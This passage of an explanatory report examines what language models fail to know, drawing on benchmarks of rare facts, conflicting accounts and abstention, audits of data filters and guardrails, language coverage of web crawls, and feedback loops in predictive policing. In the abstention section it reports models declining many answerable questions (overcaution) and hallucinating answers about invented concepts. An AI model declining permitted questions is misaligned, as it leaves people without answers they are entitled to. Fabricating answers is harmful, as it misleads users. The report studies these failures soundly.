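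To test whether frequency was the cause, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to selected questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the original data, but changed little on questions that had few, because the first model had already failed most of those.

Kandpal and colleagues compared five text collections assembled by different teams and found that the same facts tended to be common or rare in all of them, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Collecting more web text therefore seemed unlikely to help much. Performance improved only slowly with model size. Extrapolating from BLOOM, the researchers estimated that a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters, over five million times as many as BLOOM, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents.

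Models have since closed much of this gap for facts in Wikipedia. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. They first gave each model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears and asked it to continue or to answer a question about what came next. If it usually got the fact right, they counted the fact as encoded, or stored in the model. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They then asked ordinary questions without the article, in different wordings and in both directions (where a band first played, and which band first played there). The leading models failed on about a quarter to a third of the facts without step-by-step reasoning, and on 11–12% with it.

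Rarity still matters, but it affects recall more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it could recall 63% of the rare ones and 85% of the popular ones without reasoning. Reasoning narrowed that gap to about 12 points.

Models still miss many facts outside the better-known parts of Wikipedia. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models (8 to 120 billion parameters) on 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia. They counted a fact as unknown if a model got it right in fewer than a quarter of its attempts (it usually had eight). Depending on the model and the language of the question, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown. Even among the most popular tenth, each model's share of unknown facts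 was at least 58%. The true figures are probably somewhat lower because the grading program sometimes rejected correct answers. The test did not include the leading commercial models.

The models also tended to miss the same facts. When Aijaz and colleagues used the facts one model missed to predict which facts another would miss, they were right 76% to 99% of the time, which was 4 to 22 percentage points better than assuming that the second model missed every fact. A gap in the web text that all developers use would produce this pattern, although the researchers could not inspect the training data. A second model is therefore often no help in checking the first one's answer about an obscure fact.

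### Two accounts of the same fact

A quiz that accepts only one answer per question cannot show whether a model has lost a second account. Some sources give Mother Teresa's birthday as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. She was born on the 26th and baptised on the 27th, which she regarded as her "true birthday". A model that gives only the 26th would get full marks in an ordinary quiz, but it would not explain the other date to a reader who has seen it.

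In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test called ElephantBench from such cases. They started with web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data, and used a language model to find pairs of pages that gave conflicting accounts of the same detail. A program then searched the web for independent support for each account, and human reviewers made the final check. The test has 1,094 questions based on 402 disagreements, because most disagreements appear in several versions, some naming the subject and some describing it by clues.

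Pan and colleagues tested the models without web access and instructed them to give every value they recalled if reputable sources differed. An answer counted as complete if it gave all the documented accounts and no errors, and as partial if it gave only some of them.

Of the 32 models, Kimi K3 did best, with complete answers to 52.4% of questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 followed with 50.4% and 50.2%, but the test was based on 402 disagreements, so these differences may be noise. All three models recalled neither account on only 2–3% of questions, so nearly all their incomplete answers gave one account and left out the other.

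Even choosing the best of the 32 models' answers to each question left 206 questions, or 18.8%, for which no model gave every account.

Larger models did better overall, but much of their gain was in partial answers. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 2 billion parameters, gave complete answers to 1.7% of questions and partial answers to 17.0%. The largest, with 397 billion, gave complete answers to 32.3% and partial answers to 59.2%.

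Reasoning raised the share of complete answers by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, but by less than five for the larger Qwen3.5 models, and it slightly lowered the scores of the two smallest. In one case, a 4-billion-parameter model without reasoning gave both dates that sources give for Marilyn Monroe's death, 4 and 5 August 1962. With reasoning, it gave only the 5th and added that no reputable source reported a different date.

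Pan and colleagues then compared the results with the number of documents supporting each account in a public collection of web text. They estimated how the models' average results changed when one account had more support and the other's support stayed the same. The table shows the change, in percentage points, for an increase of one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale:

| Account with more documents | Complete answers | Partial answers | Failures |
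|---|---|---|---|
| The more common one | −4.0 | +14.2 | −10.2 |
| The less common one | +15.1 | −15.4 | +0.3 |

When more text repeated the common account, models failed less often but did not give complete answers more often. Complete answers were more frequent when the less common account had more support. This pattern would be expected if a model needs enough text about each account to retain it. It also fits the concern of Wachter and colleagues that models favour whatever their training text repeats most.

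The evidence for that explanation is indirect. Most developers do not disclose their training data, so the test uses the public collection as a substitute, and it may differ considerably from what each model was trained on. The figures are also only associations. Better-documented accounts may be easier to recall for another reason, such as belonging to famous people. Kandpal and colleagues retrained a model after removing documents, but nobody has retrained one with more text about the less common accounts. The test also leaves out any model released since August 2026.

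Documented accounts can also be false, and omitting a false one isn't always an error. One question concerns the number of votes reported in favour of New Zealand's marriage bill at its first reading. One news source gave 78 and another 80. Pan and colleagues describe the case as a corrected tally, so one of the numbers was wrong. A model that gave only the correct total would receive partial credit, although many readers would prefer that answer. The 52.4% therefore measures how completely models recall what sources have reported, not the share of questions they answer correctly.

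In the test, a minority account is one that fewer documents support. Many of these accounts concern dates, prices and vote counts, so the results do not directly measure how well models preserve the views or histories of minority groups.

### Saying "I don't know"

In principle, a model can avoid false answers about missing facts by abstaining, but developers have often rewarded it for guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under those rules, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

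Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the test instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. With $t = 0.9$, the penalty is 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, so abstaining is better. An answer with a 95% chance would score 0.5 on average, so it is worth giving. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge, already penalises wrong guesses more than abstentions. Kalai and colleagues doubt that such separate tests will change much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

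Abstaining reduces false answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each answered 38.8% of the questions correctly on a first check. Llama abstained more often and hallucinated on 30.0%, while Gemma hallucinated on 58.7%. But GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half the questions in the same test, which limits how useful they are.

Models also differ widely in how well they abstain. *PhantomBench* (2026) consists of questions about concepts that do not exist. The six main models it tested treated these concepts as real between 7.3% and 73.3% of the time, and the models that abstained more on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. *Know2Guess* (2026) suggests that a model can abstain when it should without declining many questions it should answer. Qwen3 8B abstained whenever it should have but also declined 36% of the questions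 it was supposed to answer. Mistral Small 3.2 abstained on 94% of the questions it should have declined and on only 4% of those it should have answered.

A model's internal state contains some information about which facts it lacks. Aijaz and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read that state after the question but before the model began its answer. The classifier separated facts the model reliably got right from facts it never got right with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.95. This is easier than sorting real questions, many of which the model gets right only some of the time, but it means developers could use this signal to detect some missing facts.

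Aijaz and colleagues also simulated a system that answers only when the model has the fact. In Arabic, this cut one model's false answers from 90.3% of questions to 1.6%, while correct answers fell only from 8.5% to 6.9%. However, the simulation relied on checking a trial response against the correct answer, which a real system could not do, so the result is best read as an upper limit on what abstention could achieve.

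Allowing a model to abstain helps much less when it knows one account but omits a second. A model that recalls 5 August as the date of Marilyn Monroe's death may give that date with high confidence. ElephantBench instructed models to say when they did not know, but the leading models still left out an account in nearly half their answers.

### Larger models and retrieval

Making models larger improves their recall of rare facts, but each further gain requires a much larger model. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models on up to 1,400 questions whose answers cannot be worked out from other knowledge. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of parameters was multiplied by a given factor. Newer models were not detectably more accurate than older ones of the same size, although they had become much better at reasoning. Li argues that better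 reasoning does not reduce the space needed to store a fact such as a founding date, although a general method can replace many worked examples. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably identify both the field and a real piece of work of computer scientists whose papers had 10 to 50 citations.

As models get larger, they recall more obscure facts. Li, who works at Pine AI, has long asked new models about Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recalled that the contest existed but gave made-up names for its challenges. By April 2026, three leading models could list real challenges from several years.

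Longer reasoning is a cheaper way to get more facts from a model, but it mainly recovers those the model has already stored. Calderon and colleagues found that in models built for reasoning, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but failed to recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts it had not stored. Among the Arab-culture facts that Aijaz and colleagues classed as unknown, at least 98.8% of the reasoning text came before a wrong answer.

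Retrieval, in which a program searches for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question, can supply facts the model never stored. When Kandpal and colleagues gave older models the right Wikipedia paragraph, accuracy rose dramatically, most of all for rare facts. An ordinary keyword search also helped, though it was slightly less likely to find the right paragraph when the fact was rare. In the Arabic simulation, adding retrieval for the missing facts raised correct answers to 87%, but this assumed that every search would succeed. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search fails, scoring that rewards guessing still encourages a model to guess.

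When sources disagree, retrieval looks like a promising way to recover the accounts that models leave out, but it is untested. The program that checked the ElephantBench questions found independent support on the web for every account that Pan and colleagues kept, so a search can usually find the missing accounts. But that program searched for each account separately and knew both in advance. An ordinary search for the date of Monroe's death may return ten pages that all give 5 August. A retrieval system could search specifically for conflicting reports, but Pan and colleagues tested the models without search, so their results don't show how many of the missing accounts it would recover.

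## Languages and communities missing from training text

A model can use search to find a fact it lacks only if somebody has written that fact down where a search program can find it, and much of what people know is never recorded that way. Miragoli (2024), in *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, describes a botany student who collects testimony from Indigenous people who harvest sweetgrass. They tell her that harvesting improves the crop, although some cut the stems and others pull up the roots. Her academic committee rejects the project because it contradicts the accepted view that harvesting damages crops, and because most of her witnesses are elderly pickers and basket-makers, not scientists. Years later, research shows that some kinds of harvesting do help. Until then, a model trained on published botany would probably have repeated the mistake, and anyone who checked its answer against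 other botany publications would have found the same mistake there.

### Who writes on the web

The people who put knowledge online are unrepresentative of those who have it. The developers of GPT-2, an early language model, trained it on web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. Miragoli cites a 2016 survey in which 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. In other surveys, women and girls made up 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's contributors. These figures are old, and because they count people rather than facts, they don't measure how much knowledge is missing.

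Counts by language are more recent. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a foundation that regularly publishes copies of part of the web. Its statistics for July 2026, which Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026), in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*, report, put 40.6% of pages in English, 1.35% in Turkish, 0.70% in Persian and 0.65% in Arabic. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares slightly earlier figures with each language's share of the world's speakers. The last column below divides one share by the other:

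| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.65 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.39 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.17 |

There are about twenty times as many pages per speaker in German as in Arabic. The imbalance is even greater on Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets. English-only datasets there make up 57.4% of the total volume, and Arabic ones 0.2%.

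A language's share of pages is a rough guide to what a model could learn. Facts about Egypt also appear in English and French, and an English page may come from Lagos or Leeds. A small share of a huge collection can also be a lot of text. Mortazavi and colleagues point to a Persian collection of 72.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and argue that Persian lacks particular kinds of text, not text in general. News, blogs and ordinary web pages can dominate a collection, while medical notes, contracts, private conversation and regional usage remain scarce. Labelled examples are also uneven, and Persian has few of the human preference ratings that developers use in post-training. Collecting more Persian news would not fill these gaps, because it would only add to the kinds of text that are already common.

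### What crawlers and language detectors miss

A crawler is a program that copies a web page, follows its links to other pages and repeats the process. Notices from Common Crawl describe crawls that start from the homepages of top-ranked sites and go at most six links further. Such a crawl could easily miss a local history society's website if no popular site links to it.

In *Expanding the Language and Cultural Coverage of Common Crawl*, Ortiz Suarez (2024) acknowledged that Common Crawl's archive has always leaned towards English, and invited volunteers to suggest pages in other languages. By September 2025, volunteers had added more than 4,700 addresses to the crawler's starting list, and Common Crawl was looking for native speakers to check them (Vaughan, 2025, *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers*). That is very few compared with the billions of pages in the archive, though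 each address can lead the crawler to others.

Developers then sort the pages with a program that detects their language, and keep those in the languages they want. The detector behind Common Crawl's statistics recognises 160 languages, while people speak about 7,000. A page in any other language gets the wrong label or none, so readers cannot tell from the published language shares how many such pages the archive holds.

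Language detectors also mislabel text in languages they are designed to identify. *CommonLID* (2026), Common Crawl's announcement of a new test for these detectors, describes one that misidentified an English reference to an article about the names of Nigeria's states as Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana. If developers build a Dagbani collection from such labels, some of it will be English.

For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked more than eighty volunteers to label the language of lines of web text, then used the labels to test eight language detectors. The test covers 109 languages. For many of these languages, earlier tests had overestimated how well detectors work on web pages, because those tests often used clean, professionally translated text.

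Developers use language detectors to sort web pages by language. For many smaller languages, most of the text available for training a detector is religious, such as translations of the Bible. A detector trained on scripture may recognise the language in a sermon but miss it in a conversation about football. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite evidence that one widely used detector, GlotLID, tends to favour religious text. Developers could therefore collect thousands of pages in a language with little about its speakers' work, food or politics.

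For the new test, the researchers used existing detectors to choose web pages for speakers of rare languages to check, because having the speakers search random pages would have taken far too long. The test therefore also lacks any text that all those detectors overlooked.

### Filters and guardrails

Before training, developers usually filter out text that looks abusive, sexual or of poor quality. After training, many add guardrails, which are separate models that check what users ask and what the main model answers. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues audited four filters and three guardrails in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026).

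They took 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl and looked for sentences that mention a gender identity or a region of origin. Two of the filters are word lists. One, which the audit calls Shutterstock, contains sexual vocabulary, and the other, Hatebase, contains slurs. Dolma and HateBERT are trained classifiers that look for toxic or abusive language. The guardrails are Llama Guard, from Meta, Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, and the research model MD-Judge. The table shows the percentage of sentences in each group that each system flagged:

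| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Western Europe | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | 48.5 | 76.8 | 46.4 | 99.3 |
| Hatebase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 15.1 | 0.2 |
| Dolma | 23.0 | 20.5 | 29.0 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 6.5 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 26.9 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 37.9 | 98.7 |

Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of Central American mentions, compared with 26.2% for all other regions together. All three guardrails flagged transgender and Central American mentions more often than mentions of the comparison groups, but only one of the four filters did. Two of the others, Hatebase and Dolma, flagged both groups less often. Stranisci and colleagues' conclusion that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often is therefore broader than their figures support.

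The rates also cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they are a poor guide to how much text about each group a filter removes. Suppose there are 10,000 sentences about cisgender people and 10,000 about transgender people, and the filters together flag 2,000 of the first and 1,000 of the second. At the rates in the table, the Shutterstock list would flag 970 of the 2,000 and 768 of the 1,000. It would then remove 9.7% of all the sentences about cisgender people and 7.7% of those about transgender people, the reverse of what the table seems to show. The starting counts are invented, and the true pattern could go either way.

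The same selection affects the guardrails' rates. If sexual vocabulary is why the sample includes more of the transgender sentences, the guardrails may be reacting to that vocabulary rather than to the mention of transgender people. Two of the three guardrails did tend to agree with the Shutterstock list.

Some groups are also small. Stranisci and colleagues analysed every region with at least 50 sentences but do not report how many each had. The percentages for Eastern Europe are all consistent with a sample of 63 sentences, and those for genderfluid and gender-nonconforming people with a sample of 55. The Central American sample must have more than 400 sentences, because a smaller one could not produce a rate of 0.2%. But when a list of sexual words flags 99.3% of a group, the sentences probably have something else in common, such as coming from a few adult websites. The audit does not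 report their sources.

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and judged whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. Dolma, for example, had flagged a description of how doctors scrape a wart to examine it, which a student wanted to keep as health information. The students agreed 85% of the time, but they chose to keep sentences so often that they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the percentages do not describe flagged text in general.

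Some of the students' decisions depended on their values. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as commodities, and 22 to keep because removing them would make sex workers less visible. Both groups include advertisements for sexual services. A larger and more varied panel might have made different choices.

The audit did not include training a model on the filtered text, so it does not show what a model would lose. Removing one sentence has little effect if a thousand others state the same fact, but it removes the fact entirely if no other sentence does. Stranisci and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Xu and colleagues in which similar filtering made a model work worse for the affected community.

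Guardrails act too late to affect what the main model learns. They can stop it from outputting information it learned, but the user then often sees a refusal and can look elsewhere. When a filter deletes text before training, the user gets no such sign that something is missing.

### Missing knowledge and failed transfer

Suppose the only written account of how a Ghanaian town got its name is in the Twi language, and somebody asks a model about it in English. The model may never have learned the account, or it may have learned it from the Twi text but be unable to use it in English. Researchers can distinguish these cases by asking the same question in both languages. If the model is right in Twi and wrong in English, the knowledge has failed to transfer. If it is wrong in both, the account is probably missing, though it may be stored but hard to recall. Researchers could check this with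 the method of Calderon and colleagues, which shows the model the text that leads up to the answer. More Twi text would help if the account is missing, but if the knowledge fails to transfer, the model needs training that connects the two languages.

Aijaz and colleagues' test of models on facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia allows part of this comparison. If the main problem were carrying knowledge out of Arabic, the models should have done well on questions in Arabic. They lacked most of the facts even then, so failed transfer cannot explain most of their errors, at least in the open models that the researchers tested.

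A model can also learn different accounts from text in different languages. Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, cites work by Kay and colleagues in which GPT gave different death tolls for the Israeli–Palestinian conflict when asked in Arabic and in Hebrew. It did the same in Turkish and Kurdish for the conflict between Turkey and Kurdish forces. The difference alone doesn't show which figure was wrong, or whether the sources counted different things. Someone who asks in only one language would have no reason to suspect another answer.

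Low scores in a language can have other causes. Mortazavi and colleagues list how a model splits words into tokens, the language of the instructions and the quality of the test. Comparisons between regions can also mislead. If the questions about France concern Paris and those about Chad concern a village, the gap in accuracy may reflect how much more people write about capitals than villages, rather than how well the model covers the two countries.

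### Wrongs to people as knowers

To show that a model is inaccurate, one compares its answers with the facts. Philosophers who study epistemic injustice ask a further question, whether somebody has suffered a wrong as a knower. Miranda Fricker, who introduced the term in 2007, described two kinds. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, summarise them as follows:

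- **Testimonial injustice** occurs when prejudice leads people to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves.
- **Hermeneutical injustice** occurs when a gap in the concepts that a society shares prevents people from understanding their own experience. Before the concept of sexual harassment existed, women who suffered it had difficulty making sense of what had happened and explaining it to others.

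The botany committee commits something like the first kind if it dismisses the pickers because of who they are. A committee that rejected the same testimony after testing it fairly could still be mistaken, but it would not have treated the pickers unjustly.

Quaresmini and colleagues try to make such wrongs measurable as the gap between an ideal condition $I^*$ and the actual one $I$:

$$\Delta_I = |I^* - I|$$

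For testimonial injustice, $I^*$ is a speaker's reliability and $I$ is the credibility she receives. If she is right 90% of the time and a ranking system treats her as right 60% of the time, the gap is 0.3. The measure can reveal a problem that equal error rates would hide, but it requires knowing how reliable the speaker is, and the sweetgrass pickers' reliability was itself in dispute. Quaresmini and colleagues also acknowledge that a credibility gap does not capture everything that makes the treatment wrong.

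Symons and Alvarado (2022), in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, argue that these wrongs can occur even when a person loses nothing else. For example, someone may benefit from help that was offered because the helper wrongly assumed she could not manage alone. They trace the danger mainly to systems that people can neither understand nor challenge. A prisoner who cannot find out how a program produced his parole decision cannot effectively contest it or offer his own account. They consider such a harm unjust when someone's standing suffers because of a marginal or subordinate social position, and it need not involve any missing text.

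Miragoli's explanation is closer to the problem of training data. Miragoli describes machine learning systems as "epistemically conformist", meaning that they treat information as relevant only when, and because, it is common. In one example, a girl searches online to understand her attraction to other girls and finds mostly sexualised material and pages written from a heterosexual perspective. She doesn't find the answer, and the results discourage her from asking. Miragoli calls this kind of unjust obstruction "zetetic injustice", from the Greek for inquiry. In a second example, an automated system rejects an asylum seeker's true story because its data contain prejudices about Black people, which harms him as someone who has knowledge to give.

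Fricker's account relies on prejudice, and it is doubtful whether a program can be prejudiced. Miragoli answers that the prejudice can lie in the structure of the information people depend on, without any person or program intending it. The philosopher Rebecca Mason objects that a concept missing from mainstream discussion may be familiar within a minority community. Miragoli accepts this but says mainstream knowledge still matters more in most people's lives, because institutions recognise it.

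When many people make independent mistakes, the most common answer is often right, as with the photo labels. Miragoli accepts that the rare views a system excludes could be those of neo-Nazis as easily as those of climate scientists. The argument is strongest where a group has had little chance to contribute, because the rarity of its views is then no evidence of whether they are true. It also fits pretraining better than post-training.

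Mollema is concerned more with missing concepts than with missing facts. The Akan people of Ghana have the concepts of *okra*, which gives life to the body, and *ntoro*, a spiritual inheritance from the father. In July 2025 Mollema asked ChatGPT what gives life to the body, what drives a person, why humans are social beings and how fatherhood shapes children. None of the answers mentioned these or two related Akan concepts. Mollema accepts that a model can probably define the words when asked, but objects that it does not use them to explain anything unless the user brings them up. A test of factual knowledge, such as defining the words, would not detect this problem.

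Mollema argues that Ghanaians who rely on models that explain life in Western terms may gradually stop using their own terms, a danger Mollema calls "generative hermeneutical erasure". One objection is that Akan and Western ways of thinking overlap a great deal. For example, everybody takes an umbrella when it looks like rain. Mollema replies that the overlap survives because it is common, so people stand to lose the differences. ChatGPT's default answers to one user's four questions do not show that anyone has stopped using a concept. Showing that would require following the people who use these systems over several years.

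### Would better data be enough?

Even perfect training data, with every language represented, would not prevent some similar harms. *Hidden Risks* (Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann, 2025) describes a well-qualified job applicant rejected by an automated system for reasons no one can explain, and a business owner who asks her bank about a refused loan and receives a huge technical file she can't read. Neither example assumes biased data or a wrong decision. Rebera and colleagues call the lasting distress of being unable to make sense of such events "hermeneutic harm". They think it is probably not a form of hermeneutical injustice, because it arises at least partly in response to an ongoing epistemic injustice, such as receiving less information than one is due.

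Better multilingual models may solve part of the problem where its cause is missing text. The leading models have already stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, and a model that carries knowledge well between languages could give a Persian speaker facts recorded only in English. It could not supply what the sweetgrass pickers knew before anyone recorded it. Mollema's objection would also still apply to a model fluent in Twi if its explanations relied on concepts from English text. Mollema cites studies in which GPT's values and style of reasoning most resembled those of people in rich Western countries, a tendency that persisted in multilingual models. Those studies were of earlier systems, so newer ones may behave differently.

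Communities do not always want more of their text in training data. A group may regard some knowledge as sacred, or fear that companies will profit from its knowledge of plants without asking or paying. Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers consult people about how training text represents them and follow the principle of data sovereignty, under which communities control the data about them. Common Crawl launched an Opt-Out Registry in 2025 and is still refining it (Skrenta, 2026, *Q2 2026 Update*).

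A community that opts out of AI training can withdraw its own website, but it usually has no control over what missionaries, anthropologists and tourists have published about it. A model trained on what remains would learn about the community only from outsiders.

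## Predictions that shape the next training set

A system already in use can affect what goes into its next training set. Its predictions direct people's attention to certain cases, which determines what they record, and those records train the next version. With selective labels, a loan officer's or judge's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. In a feedback loop, the system's predictions help determine this, so a mistake in one version can produce data that seem to confirm it.

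Police records depend heavily on where officers go. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites a study of arrests in New York for possessing marijuana in public. After the police adopted a policy of pursuing minor offences, these arrests rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. Arrests by officers who patrolled public housing rose from none to 3,769 over those years, while arrests by transit police fell from 499 in 1995 to 57 in 2003. A model trained on these records would have learned that marijuana use had moved from the transit system to public housing, although the records could equally reflect a change in where the police were looking.

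### Two districts with equal crime

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop with an urn of coloured balls. A city has two districts, and each ball stands for a crime recorded in one of them. Every day the police draw a ball at random, put it back and patrol the district where that crime was recorded. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball for that district. On average, patrols are therefore proportional to recorded crime, and only the district that the police visit can gain a record.

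Suppose the urn starts with one ball for each district, crime is equal in both, and every patrol finds one crime. If the first patrol goes to A, the urn then holds two balls for A and one for B, so A has a two-in-three chance of the next patrol. The split has no tendency to return to half and half. A's share of patrols settles at a value that depends on luck in the early draws, and with one starting ball per district, every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely. There is a 50% chance that one district ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols.

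In general, the long-run share follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With ten balls for each district, extreme results are less likely, but A's share will still end up below 29% or above 71% about one time in twenty. Testing against held-back records would not expose the error, because if A has received 70% of the patrols, about 70% of those records will also come from A.

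With equal crime, an early difference tends to persist, but it has no tendency to grow. It does grow if the crime rates differ even slightly. Suppose patrols find a crime 11% of the time in A and 10% of the time in B. A then has about 52% of the crime, but in the long run its share of patrols approaches 100%. This can take a very long time. Ignoring chance, the numbers of balls for the two districts satisfy

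$$n_B = c\, n_A^{10/11}$$

where $c$ depends on the starting numbers. An urn that began with ten balls for each district would need about 1.35 million recorded crimes before A's share of patrols reached 74%. A system that always sent patrols to the district with the most recorded crime, instead of dividing them in proportion, could fix on one district almost at once.

Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding some records of the crimes that patrols discover, with a larger share discarded in districts that receive more patrols. Suppose A gets 700 of 1,000 patrols, B gets 300, and every patrol finds one crime. The police keep records of 30% of the crimes found in A and 70% of those found in B, which adds 210 records for each district. The split of patrols then moves back towards equal. With the rates of 11% and 10%, new records arrive in the ratio 11 to 10, and A's share settles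 at the correct 52%.

This works like importance weighting, because a crime counts for more where patrols are rare. Neither method can correct the figures for a district that receives no patrols. The police must also know which crimes their patrols discovered. If officers record minor offences more readily in A than in B, the corrected figures will still overstate crime in A.

Crimes that residents report depend less on patrols. Ensign and colleagues find that including them weakens the loop, but that it persists without the correction. Residents' reports are also incomplete. Isaac cites American survey data from 1973 to 2005 in which victims told the police about only 40% of non-fatal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes.

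### The Oakland simulation

In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac tried out a real policing algorithm on drug crimes that the police had recorded in Oakland, California. The algorithm came from PredPol, a company whose software many American police departments have used. It divides a city into squares and estimates the crime rate in square $n$ at time $t$ as

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}$$

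Here $\mu_n$ is the square's background rate, and the $t_i$ are the times of earlier recorded crimes there. Each new record raises the predicted rate by $\theta\omega$, and the increase then fades at a speed set by $\omega$.

For comparison, Lum and Isaac used a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived. Isaac said the estimates spread across the city, while police records were concentrated in West Oakland and around Fruitvale, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. The algorithm's predictions matched the pattern in the police records, and Black residents would have received targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents.

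Lum and Isaac's study was a simulation, so no officer patrolled the chosen squares. The Markup (2021), a news site, points out that the study used none of the predictions PredPol had actually sent to police. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would add records, with a 20% chance each day of discovering more crime in a targeted square. The algorithm's crime predictions then became increasingly concentrated in the squares it had already chosen.

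Critics objected that people do not always use drugs at home and that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that about 65% of the records were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offered a comparison that didn't rely on the police. Lum adds that the feedback result does not depend on the estimates of drug use. The result still assumes that patrols increase the number of records, which a simulation cannot test.

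### Evidence from real patrols

The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) analysed more than 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had delivered to police, and found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not. A feedback loop could produce this pattern, but so could a real difference in crime or a bias in the original records.

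Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, give evidence against the effect from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions. Each day, officers received a map of twenty target squares from either the algorithm or a human analyst, assigned at random. Arrests in the target squares were about twice as high on the algorithm's days. But arrests per crime did not rise in any division, and the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

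The trial provides only limited evidence about feedback. The algorithm used reports of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report, so the extra arrests were not added to its data. The analysts may also have kept returning to the same places, in which case their maps and the algorithm's would share the problem. According to The Markup, PredPol's founders ran this research. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the result might not hold for a system trained on arrests or on offences that police can choose whether to pursue.

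Isaac reanalysed the trial using arrests per 100,000 residents and reported a significant increase for Black residents in the target squares, but applied a test designed for counts to these rates. Black people made up only 3.4% of residents in one division, so a few arrests there could produce a high rate, which the test would process as if it were a count of many arrests. The reanalysis is therefore weak evidence that the software increased racial disparities, although the original result doesn't prove that the software had no effect on them.

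Jabri (2021), in *Algorithmic Policing*, comes closer to testing the loop by measuring how patrols affect crime records. In November 2019, a large American city changed the types of crime that PredPol used to choose its squares. The software kept calculating the old squares without showing them to officers, so Jabri could compare squares assigned for patrol with similar unassigned ones. For every 1,000 squares in a shift, patrols prevented about three serious property and violent crimes, a reduction of nearly 30%.

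For these crimes, patrols instead reduce the number of records, so the predicted risk falls and the software may send officers elsewhere. This can be a mistake like the one about asthma and pneumonia, since a square may have looked safe only because police were patrolling it.

Reports of gunshots, however, increased by about 0.5 per 1,000 squares, compared with an average of 0.49. There was weaker evidence that traffic incidents, which the police often discover themselves, also rose. The software used reports of gunshots as an input, so its predictions increased some of its own data, even though the fall in serious crime was larger. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on the type of crime. The risk is therefore greater for a model trained on traffic stops or drug arrests than for one trained on burglaries.

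How the police behave also matters. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, tested patrols at predicted high-crime locations in Pittsburgh for a year. Serious violent crime was 25.3% lower there than at similar locations without the extra patrols, and they found no evidence of excessive arrests of minority residents. Department policy told officers to engage with residents and avoid aggressive enforcement, and the researchers stress that their findings depend on this approach.

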